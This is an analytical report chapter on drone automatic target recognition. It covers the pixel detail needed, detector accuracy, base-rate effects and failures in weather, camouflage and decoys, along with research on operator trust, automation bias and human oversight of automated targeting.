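Detection means finding an object in the picture, recognition means assigning it to a class such as person, truck or tank, and identification means establishing that the object or person is a lawful target. A program that labels a tractor as a tank has detected a real object but misclassified it. Software can be good at detection in clear conditions and is usually worse at recognition. It can identify a target only in the few cases where the type of object largely determines whether it is a lawful target.

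Engineers often use "identification" to mean only naming the exact model, such as a T-72 tank rather than a T-90. A manufacturer that advertises automatic identification may mean no more than this.

### How many pixels each step needs

In the 1950s John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail people needed to make out military objects. He counted pairs of lines, one dark and one light, across the object's smaller dimension. In a digital picture, one pair takes up two pixels. To succeed half the time, his observers needed about one pair to detect an object, four to recognise its class and 6.4 to name its model.

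*Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) gives a formula for other amounts of detail:

p = r^x / (1 + r^x), where x = 2.7 + 0.7r

Here p is the probability of success, and r is the number of line pairs on the object divided by the number needed for an even chance. With Johnson's thresholds, the formula produces these probabilities:

| Pixels across the object's smaller dimension | Detect it | Recognise its class | Name its model |
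|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | under 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 11% | 3% |
| 8 | over 99% | 50% | 19% |
| 16 | over 99% | 94% | 69% |

The number of pixels across an object in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. With the same lens and clear air, a drone crew with an even chance of detecting a truck from 6.4 kilometres away would have to fly the drone to within one kilometre for an even chance of identifying the model.

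These figures are averages for people who have enough time to study the image. Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, note that Johnson used a limited number of objects, and they ran new experiments with many more armoured vehicles. For a given vehicle against a given background, the real recognition range can differ from a model's prediction by a factor of three or more.

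Software has a pixel limit too, and it can be stricter. *HEROIC* (2026), which describes a system for teams of search robots, measured the limit on 64,000 detections. The system's false-alarm filter did no better than chance when the object was under 20 pixels high, and became reliable at about 30. With the robots' wide-angle camera, a standing person is 30 pixels high at 13.8 metres, or at 7.6 metres if rubble hides almost half of the body. A longer lens increases the range, but it narrows the view in the same proportion, so the drone takes longer to search the same ground.

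### How a detector produces a label and a score

Modern detectors are neural networks trained on many thousands of pictures in which annotators have drawn a labeled box around each vehicle and person. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its boxes and labels come close to the annotators'. In flight, the trained network produces many candidate boxes for each video frame and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for every class in its training data.

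*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main families of detection models. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") uses a single network to predict boxes and classes, and is fast enough for live video. Most versions then delete any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring one. DETR uses each object's surroundings and outputs a set of objects directly, so it doesn't need this step. In both families, the operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the screen shows a box that scored 0.51 but not one that scored 0.49.

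Target recognition software can only assign labels from the classes it was trained on. If these were "tank", "truck" and "car", it will either label a combine harvester as one of the three or not report it.

The score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, explains that when a calibrated detector gives predictions a score of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. Engineers can check calibration on pictures similar to the training set, but it often fails on pictures that differ from that set.

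### Why rare targets produce mostly false reports

Three measures describe a detector's mistakes. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that the software reports. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it reports as targets. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is what a crew needs to know when the software marks an object on the screen as a target.

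Precision depends heavily on how common targets are. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects along a road and 10 of them are real targets. The software has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. It reports 9 of the 10 targets, but also 5% of the other 990 objects, which is about 50. The crew gets about 59 reports, and only 15% of them are right. The same software does very differently where targets are more or less common:

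| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for 90% of reports to be right with only 10 targets present. An engineer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more real targets.

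Errors on successive looks are far from independent, because a rock that resembles a truck in one frame will probably still resemble one in the next. This limits how much a second look helps. If the errors were independent, requiring two reports of the same object would leave about eight true reports and two or three false ones.

Scores can also become miscalibrated when targets are rarer than they were in testing. If half the objects in a test set were targets, about 95% of the reports would be right, which would justify an average score of about 0.95. Over the road with 10 targets, reports with the same scores would be right 15% of the time, even with the same software and camera. A force that wants to interpret scores as probabilities therefore has to estimate how common targets are in the area it is flying over.

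Search and rescue teams have had this problem. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a test by the researchers Manzini and Murphy of a detector that had 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on a standard set of mountain images. When they ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, it produced no useful lead. The detector labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and it also missed members of the search party, so the rarity of people in the frames was not the only problem. On another set of images, from a police search over forest, programs that flag anything unlike its surroundings had a precision below 3.5%.

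### What recent tests have measured

Most tests report mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. To calculate it, researchers vary the threshold, average the precision over the range of detection rates, and then average across the classes. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box closely enough, and stricter versions of the measure repeat the calculation, requiring closer overlap each time. An mAP of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half the reports are right. The measure is mainly useful for comparing detectors, or for comparing one detector's performance under different conditions.

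Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors that had not been trained on military images. The test set had 3,316 military frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, filmed in snowy Norway and in milder weather in France. Even with a lenient overlap requirement, the best detector scored only about 27 on aerial views. With the strict requirement, none reached 10 on aerial views of objects with an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels.

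Some of these low scores understate how useful the software is, because the detector sometimes found the tank but left the gun barrel out of its box, which would hardly matter to a crew. The aerial views also all came from France and the ground views from Norway, so the test can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location. But other evidence also suggests that recognition is harder from above. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade's research, reports that two widely used detectors scored 30% and 50% lower on aerial pictures than on ordinary ones.

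Target recognition software is much more accurate on pictures similar to those it was trained on. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared drone footage, mostly filmed from 40 to 120 metres up. It scored 63.3 mAP (mean average precision) on new pictures from the same collections and 50.8 on an unfamiliar collection with a similar viewpoint. On another unfamiliar collection, which a drone had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, it scored 25.6.

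Some test sets are harder than others, so it is safer to compare two detectors on the same images. When Eker and colleagues added about a thousand real infrared images from the low-flying collection to the training data, the score on that collection rose from 25.6 to 52.3. Using colour images of the same scenes that another program had converted into imitation infrared instead raised it to about 40. A force that plans to fly in a new region or fit a new camera could therefore improve its software a good deal by collecting local images first.

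Drone video makes it easy to overstate a detector's accuracy. Frames taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the detector is tested partly on scenes it was trained on. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of thermal target recognition, separates tests at distances similar to those in the training data from tests at different distances. A buyer should ask which kind of test produced a quoted figure.

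Armed forces publish few accuracy figures for their target recognition software. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the US Army has tried its software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, in which a drone flying over snow ranked several objects and struck an armoured engineering vehicle within limits that people had set. This is evidence that such a system can work, but a commander can learn almost nothing from one success about how often it will work.

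### Weather, darkness, camouflage and decoys

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on pictures from two search and rescue collections, adding simulated smoke, dust, rain, floodwater and poor light. They set each detector's threshold on clear pictures and kept it fixed, as a crew in flight would have to. On one collection, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11%. Reducing the light to about a twentieth of normal, which they compare to dim dusk, brought recall to zero for all three on both collections. On 300 real night photographs, the software found 2 of 759 people.

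The work is a preprint by two high-school students, who released their code and results for others to check. It concerns colour cameras, and a thermal camera would avoid much of the problem with darkness. The detectors mostly failed by reporting nothing, which is a more general concern. An operator can notice a badly placed box, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software has missed everyone on it.

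Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores does not recover the objects it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews experiments on road scenes in which a detector's main failure under changed conditions was missing objects. In fog, recalibration made the scores more reliable, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Misses limit any system that lowers its own automation level when confidence is low, because a missed object has no score to trigger the change.

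Bad weather can also make targets harder to recognise. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models that match pictures to written descriptions, using 18 types of military vehicle. One model identified 81% of vehicles correctly in clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by 60 percentage points when simulated rain streaks covered about 80% of the picture, but by only 22 when solid bars covered the same share. Heavy rain or snow may therefore make a tank harder to recognise than a wall that hides half of it.

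The same experiments show how a better clear-weather score can mislead a buyer. Extra training on vehicle photographs raised another model's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. But the share of that accuracy the model kept in simulated snow, averaged over all amounts of snow, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures shows that average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%.

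Camouflage is meant to cause the same kind of failure. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of uncovered military vehicle. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 86.6 on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, followed closely by netting. Multi-spectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface more than its outline, lowered it less. Adding training pictures with artificial camouflage raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without hurting performance on uncovered ones.

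The photographs were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicles were mostly still easy to find. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicle types apart. Camouflage would probably also make vehicles harder to detect from a drone, because the same vehicle covers far fewer pixels.

Decoys cause the opposite error. An inflatable tank with a heater inside has roughly the right shape and warmth, so software trained to recognize real tanks can label it "tank". More training pictures of real tanks won't necessarily help. A crew has to look for other evidence, such as tracks in the mud, movement or radio traffic. Public test results on decoys are scarce, perhaps because neither the makers of decoys nor the makers of detectors gain by publishing them. A commander should therefore not assume that a figure from an ordinary test holds against an enemy who uses decoys.

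### What a picture cannot show

Even when the picture is sharp and the software correctly labels a "man with rifle", the crew still needs to know whether he is a fighter, a civilian or someone surrendering. That may depend entirely on facts the image doesn't show, such as whether he belongs to an armed group or what he did an hour earlier. Herders and night watchmen in many countries carry rifles. In a thermal image, a wounded man lying still can have the same outline as a sniper.

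Surrender sometimes has visible signs, such as raised hands or a white cloth. But an arm may be only a pixel or two wide in a thermal image, the gesture may last a few seconds, and a detector with the single class "person" has no label for it. Engineers could train a detector to recognize raised hands, and detecting them would be a useful reason to stop an attack. But it would be dangerous to treat the absence of raised hands as evidence that someone is still fighting.

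Software trained to label people directly as "fighters" needs example pictures that someone has already sorted into fighters and civilians. Unless the sorters have other information about each person, they can go only by clothing, weapons, age, sex and place. The software would learn to reproduce their guesses, and it might score very well on a test labelled by the same sorters even if those guesses were wrong.

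Vehicles are easier to identify, but a vehicle's type doesn't always show whether it is a valid target. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A tank may also be a wreck, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge cars, trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class, and they note that a human operator would still have to judge the threat.

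A person watching the same video as the software can't see anyone's status either, which is a reason to distrust an approval based on the video alone. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, testified to members of Congress that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Identification usually needs other sources, such as reports from troops nearby, intercepted messages or hours of earlier observation. Software can help combine these sources, but its accuracy in image tests is then weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

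In a few cases, the type of object is almost enough to show that it is a military target. TechRadar mentions the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. An air-defence radar can be recognised by its signal, and civilians have little reason to operate one. Even then, the software only identifies the radar, and someone still has to consider who is near it.

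### The case for software over tired people

The best argument for relying on the software is that people are not very good at identifying targets either, because they are slow and get tired and bored. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of research on sustained attention, cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Software does not decline in this way, because it processes every frame of a shift in the same way.

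Software can search aerial images much faster than people can. In the *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) experiments, people took about 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres for a partly hidden person, and they did worse as distance and cover increased. A detector could process the same area in under a tenth of a second. At those rates, a square kilometre would take a person about two hours and the software under 40 seconds. Software can also be more accurate in some conditions. *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) found that AI was better than people at detecting objects at long range in thermal infrared.

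Other evidence suggests that people identify targets better than software does. In 2024 Nordot relayed figures from Bloomberg on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. These figures are a poor guide to current systems because they are old and come from press reports that did not describe the test. But the sharp drop in snow is consistent with the later experiments on weather.

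People don't always get worse at detecting things the longer they work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved as a session went on. The paper suggests this is partly because a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, while a blip on a radar screen vanishes. Live drone video is more like radar, but an analyst can pause recorded frames and study them like a mammogram. How software compares with a tired human therefore depends partly on how the force has arranged the human's work.

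The evidence supports a high level of automation for sweeping large areas, provided the software has passed tests with the same sensor, height, terrain and weather. It gives much less support for automating judgements about what the sweep finds. Some of the software's weaknesses may shrink quickly, because larger models did better than smaller ones in both Liezenga's and van Woerden's tests, and the hardware that a drone can carry keeps improving. A larger model may also extract more information from each pixel, but it can't recover details that the camera never recorded or tell which side a person is on from their outline.

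## How do operators rely on target recognition that makes mistakes?

Target recognition software will keep making mistakes, so the results depend partly on how the operator responds to what it reports. Checking every box the software draws on the screen takes up much of the time it could have saved, but an operator who accepts every box without checking accepts the software's errors too.

### Trust that fits the machine

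John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the standard account of this problem. It defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust. An overloaded operator may accept target labels she doesn't trust because she has no time to check them.

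Operators who trust the machine too much stop checking it, which researchers call misuse. Those who trust it too little turn down useful help, which is called disuse. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of disuse from the US Army. Operators of the Shadow, a surveillance drone, sometimes reject its highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, using a long checklist that adds chances for error.

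An operator's trust in a detector can match its average accuracy and still be too high or too low in most places. If a detector is right 95% of the time over desert and 55% over a town, an operator who expects 75% in both places will check too much over the desert and too little over the town. Lee and See therefore argue that trust should rise and fall as much as the machine's ability does, and should be specific to a particular function and time.

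People can base their trust in a machine on its record, on how it works, or on what its designers built it for. Its record is a poor guide to how it will perform in new conditions. A crew that knows its target recognition software was trained on pictures without snow has a reason to doubt it in the first snowfall, before it makes any visible mistakes.

Operators also compare the machine with themselves. In experiments that Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, people tended to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and to use the automation otherwise.

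The amount of trust people need also depends on the risk. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a small plane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. In their account, the crew step in when their trust falls below a threshold, which was very low during taxiing and highest during landing. The evidence is thin, because three engineers and two pilots estimated their own past trust from recordings. But the idea fits target recognition well. A crew could sensibly use a program to decide where to point the camera but refuse to use its labels to support a strike.

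### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. The first is compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds. A drone operator complies when she turns the camera towards a box the software has drawn. The second is "reliance", which Meyer used more narrowly than in everyday speech to mean feeling free to do something else while the alarm is silent.

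False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, which is the operator's readiness to respond when the software marks something. After it has drawn ten boxes around rocks, she will be slower to look at the eleventh, which may contain a truck. Misses should mainly make her less willing to assume that an area is clear because the software has marked nothing there. If she knows that it fails to mark some people, she has to keep scanning the raw video, and her other work suffers.

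Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and their colleagues at the University of Illinois found roughly this pattern in simulated drone missions in 2005 and 2006. The results of a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley fit it less well. False alarms harmed performance more than misses did on the task the machine was helping with, and at least as much on the other task. The researchers suggested that false alarms had lowered trust in the whole system, both when it gave an alarm and when it didn't. This is plausible because an operator who checks a false alarm discovers the error, while a miss affects her trust only if she finds out about it.

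Some errors also reduce trust more than others. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann argued in a 2007 review that trust falls when a machine gets an apparently easy target wrong. This is a problem for recognition software because the cases that are hard for it are often easy for people. A detector may pick out a distant warm dot that no person would notice, then label a nearby tractor as a tank. An operator who remembers that mistake may undervalue the software's help in spotting distant objects.

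### Where the 70% threshold comes from

At a US workshop on military robots in November 2004, Wickens advised designers to automate only functions that are reliable enough, and said that reliability below 70 to 80% degrades performance. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) records the advice but cites no study for the figure.

The likely basis is a review by Wickens and Dixon, published as a technical report in 2005 and as a journal article in 2007. They collected 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its benefit. The fitted benefit was zero at a reliability of 0.70, and below that, people did worse on average with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload.

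*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) cites the same review for the finding that operators often ignore alerts when reliability is below about 70%. But a poor aid can still be worse than none, because a busy operator may keep using it to save effort and so repeat its mistakes.

The 70% threshold is the point where an average line crosses zero, so nothing sudden happens there. A bigger difficulty is that "reliability" can mean the share of all cases the machine gets right, which depends heavily on how rare targets are. On the road with 10 real targets among 1,000 objects, only 15% of the software's reports were right, but it still classified about 950 of the objects correctly. That makes it 95% reliable, well above the threshold. Software that never reported anything would be 99% reliable by the same measure.

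A contract that requires "at least 80% reliability" guarantees very little. The buyer needs to specify a detection rate, a false alarm rate and how common targets must be in the test.

Later experiments with recognition aids don't show a clear threshold at 70% either. In 2011 Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman gave people supervising several simulated vehicles a recognition aid of low, medium or high reliability. Overall, the person and the aid did better together than either did alone.

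How much aided target recognition helps can depend on the operator's workload. In a 2008 study, *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues had 64 students and cadets search for targets with a ground robot, with and without the aid. Overall, the aid made no significant difference to the share of targets they identified at the robot's checkpoints, but its effect depended on whether they also had to listen for a radio call sign. Averaged across the published group results, participants with this extra task identified about 90% of targets with the aid and 82% without it, while the others identified about 86% with it and 89% without it. A trial with a light workload may therefore understate how much an aid would help on a busy mission.

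### Two aids with the same reliability

The US Army Research Laboratory studied false alarms and misses in a simulated tank. Participants acted as the gunner and looked for enemy soldiers around their vehicle while controlling a ground robot and answering questions over a radio. Drone operators face a similar problem of dividing attention between a search and other work, although their control stations differ from a tank.

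*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes two of these experiments. In the first, 20 students had an aid that made no mistakes. A belt with eight vibrating pads showed the direction of each enemy soldier, sometimes along with an on-screen icon. The aid significantly improved detection of enemy soldiers and performance on the other tasks. But it marked only enemies, so participants had to spot and report civilians on their own. They noticed 45% of the civilians without the aid and 28% with it.

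This may be the most worrying result in the series for armed drones. The aid worked perfectly, and people still paid less attention to those the law protects, so better recognition of enemies would not solve the problem. A crew would need some other reason to look at the rest of the picture, such as software that also marks apparent civilians, although that software would miss some of them.

In their second experiment, Chen and Terrence told 24 students that their aid was unreliable. Half the students used an aid prone to false alarms, and the other half used one prone to misses. Each aid was right 12 times out of 20, a reliability of 60%. The last two rows of the table below give the range of average results across three versions of the robot task.

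| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers marked | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 56% | 100% |
| Enemy soldiers found by participants | 55% to 78% | 50% to 61% |
| Civilians noticed by participants | 32% to 44% | 41% to 58% |

People with the miss-prone aid received only two useful alerts per mission but found five or six soldiers, so they must have found at least three by themselves. People with the other aid received an alert for every soldier but still missed about a quarter to nearly half of them.

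In this experiment, the type of aid had no significant effect on the average number of soldiers found. But when the researchers combined comparable data from both experiments, people with the false-alarm-prone aid found significantly more soldiers than people with the miss-prone aid. Someone told only that an aid was 60% reliable would miss that difference. The second experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether either aid was worse than having no aid.

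Results also varied with participants' attentional control, the ability to concentrate and switch between tasks, which they had rated in a questionnaire. Those with lower scores found more soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid. They followed its alerts, which worked well because it never missed a soldier. With the miss-prone aid, they relied too much on the absence of alerts and found fewer soldiers as the robot task became harder.

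Participants with higher scores often disregarded the false-alarm-prone aid, and they noticed more civilians with the miss-prone one. Reports differ on whether this group also found more enemy soldiers with the miss-prone aid. Chen and Terrence report that it did, while *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes its performance as similar with either aid.

This pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether false alarms or misses do more harm. But the study split 24 students by aid and by questionnaire score, leaving about six in each group, and the questionnaire measured the students' opinion of their own attention. This evidence is too weak to use for choosing drone crews, though a force could treat it as a reason to test an aid with many different operators and to look at the worst results as well as the average.

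### Whether operators notice a worse aid

Students may not behave like trained crews, so Wilson and colleagues' study of 22 qualified US Army drone operators is valuable. The operators carried out an hour-long mission in the Army's own simulator, where their main job was to look for an important person in an area crowded with civilians. A recognition aid also reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or reject each report. The aid was 90% accurate, with 10% false positives, for 11 operators and 70% accurate, with 30% false positives, for the other 11.

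Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. (The report prints a t value of 3.0 beside one p value of 0.77, which is presumably a slip for 0.3.) But on two single questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. These questions were picked from a larger set, so they are weaker evidence than the full questionnaires.

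These results don't rule out an effect of reliability on trust. The researchers planned for 34 operators and expected a large effect, but the pandemic cut recruitment short and the effect was small. Both aids were also at or above Wickens's threshold. An operator who checks ten reports would find, on average, one false report from the better aid and three from the worse, which is little evidence for judging an aid's reliability. This is a problem for any force that hopes its crews will learn that reliability on the job.

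Most of the operators came to the simulator after working more than 12 hours that day, and the researchers tested whether tiredness affected their trust in the aid. Trust in the better aid was 5.0 points higher than trust in the worse one among the most tired operators, but only 0.4 points higher among the least tired. This suggests that tired operators may be more sensitive to an aid's quality, although some earlier research found that they simply depend on machines more. The study divided only 22 people between two aids and three levels of tiredness, so the result is tentative and needs further testing.

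The researchers recorded how the operators used the aid, but their published results concern what the operators said about it. Stated trust can be a misleading guide to use. In the tank simulator, participants with high and low attentional control reported similar trust in the aid but used it quite differently. An armed force testing a recognition aid should therefore slip in some wrong labels and count how many its operators accept.

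### Automation bias

An operator who accepts a wrong label without looking at the other evidence shows automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information. This bias can lead to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine reported nothing, and to errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored less well than students with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right.

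Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger and more recent experiment on national security, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not vary how much each person knew about AI, so the experiment can't show how training would affect soldiers. Still, the results are a reason to check whether a short introductory course makes crews more careful with AI or only more comfortable using it.

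Few published experiments test automation bias on serving military personnel, and recent work with them relies more on interviews. *Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them in the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one occasion when they decided to intervene in automated flight. In three of the nine cases, the aircraft had a fault that the system had not yet reported, so those pilots had evidently not assumed that the lack of a warning meant nothing was wrong.

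This is encouraging, but the researchers asked about occasions when somebody intervened and nothing disastrous followed, so the interviews could not cover faults that pilots never noticed. They also concerned flying, where drifting off course or losing power soon makes a fault apparent. A wrong label on a truck may produce no further sign until after a strike, and sometimes not even then. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, which shows how serious such an error can be.

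### When the machine fires unless someone stops it

Under management by exception, a wrong attack goes ahead if the operator makes an error of omission and fails to stop it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared this arrangement with three lower levels of automation. Twelve people, most of them Air Force officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets within set times. During the mission, new orders added threats and targets, changed assignments or sent a drone home.

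The researchers assigned each person to one form of decision support:

- **Level 1:** the computer displayed the plan as a table.
- **Level 2:** it displayed the plan as a timeline.
- **Level 4:** it also predicted busy periods and recommended changes to relieve them.
- **Level 6:** it armed and fired the weapons according to the plan, and gave the operator 30 seconds to stop each action.

Level 6, management by exception, produced the best results on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. A force that considered only speed and completed tasks might choose level 6, even though the destruction of friendly targets might be reason to forbid it.

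The result is easy to understand, because at level 6 the operator only had to miss a countdown while dealing with another drone for the computer's mistake to go through. The mistake also need not have involved target recognition, since correctly following an outdated plan can be as dangerous as mislabeling a vehicle.

People performed worst at Level 4, which the researchers had not expected. The display of predicted problems led them to try to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once, and they became overwhelmed. They would have done better to deal with the next few minutes. Extra advice can therefore worsen performance even when a person still makes every decision.

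The experiment split twelve people across four automation levels, or about three at each, which is too few to estimate how often management by exception leads to friendly-fire deaths. The simulation is also two decades old. It is still useful because it shows that one setting can improve the average result while worsening the rare, disastrous one, which a test that reports only an overall score could easily miss.

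### Which remedies work

Telling operators how reliable an aid is takes little effort and seems to help. In a 2009 experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, 24 people used an imperfect aid to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. The half who were told its reliability adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately when reliability changed than those who had to work it out for themselves. But an overall figure doesn't show which of the aid's identifications are wrong, and it will be misleading if conditions differ from those of the test.

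A confidence score for each case is more useful than a figure for overall reliability, if the score is sound. Some of the best evidence comes from John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), who tested 30 flying instructors in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

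Confidence scores don't always improve decisions. In a 2020 study of an AI that predicted people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing its confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. A score can improve a decision only if the person has information the system lacks. Drone operators often have such information, for example from a report by nearby troops or from watching the same truck for an hour. Scores don't help with targets the system misses.

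Explanations have a more mixed record. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of military training land, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. An explanation of why it might err restored their trust and made them use it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Similarly, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI's individual recommendations made people more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve on showing its confidence.

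An explanation is most likely to help if the operator can check it quickly against the picture. If the system labels a vehicle "tank, because of the gun barrel", she can look for the barrel. A coloured patch over the whole vehicle may make the label look more scientific without helping her check it.

Training people on an aid's errors changes how they use it, though not always enough. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the rest. But the training did not reliably prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis, and checking more evidence doesn't help much if the operator has already made up her mind.

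Designers can reduce over-reliance by having the operator make her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. On a drone they would also slow the operator down, so they suit a planned strike much better than a search with hundreds of boxes an hour. For a search, a force could hide the label on a small sample of boxes and compare the operator's answers with the software's, which would also give it a running estimate of how often each is wrong.

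## How does the level of automation affect the operator's alertness?

Hiding labels to test an operator only works if she is awake and looking at the screen. A higher level of automation can make that less likely, because it takes away the small jobs that used to fill a shift and leaves her watching a machine, rarely having to intervene.

### Arousal, workload, fatigue and attention

"Alertness" means arousal, the operator's physical and mental activation, but people also use the word for workload, fatigue or attention, which can change separately.

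Workload is how much the job demands compared with what the operator can manage. Fatigue is a loss of capacity that builds up through long effort, lost sleep or work during normal sleeping hours. Attention is what the operator is focusing on. An operator absorbed in a thriller on her phone may be wide awake and well rested while paying no attention to the drone. An exhausted operator may be highly aroused during a firefight and still be exhausted when it ends.

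The automation level directly changes the operator's workload. Its effect on her arousal and attention depends on how she uses the time it frees, and her fatigue depends at least as much on her shift schedule as on the automation level.

### The inverted U

Textbooks commonly teach that people perform best at moderate arousal and worse when they are drowsy or very stressed, which makes an upside-down U on a graph. Textbooks usually credit this idea to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them an electric shock for each mistake. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but when dim light made the choice hard, the mice learned fastest with a medium shock.

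Yerkes and Dodson's experiment differs greatly from a drone crew's work. They used only a few mice for each strength of shock, and they measured learning, not performance at a familiar job. They didn't measure arousal. Donald Hebb drew the well-known curve for arousal in 1955, and in a 1994 history of the "law" Karl Teigen showed how later writers had replaced shock strength with motivation, anxiety or whatever else they were studying.

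The curve is also too easy to fit to results afterwards. Researchers can say that an operator with little to do was under-aroused if she does badly, or near the peak if she does well. Measuring arousal separately would prevent this, but the usual bodily measures often give conflicting results.

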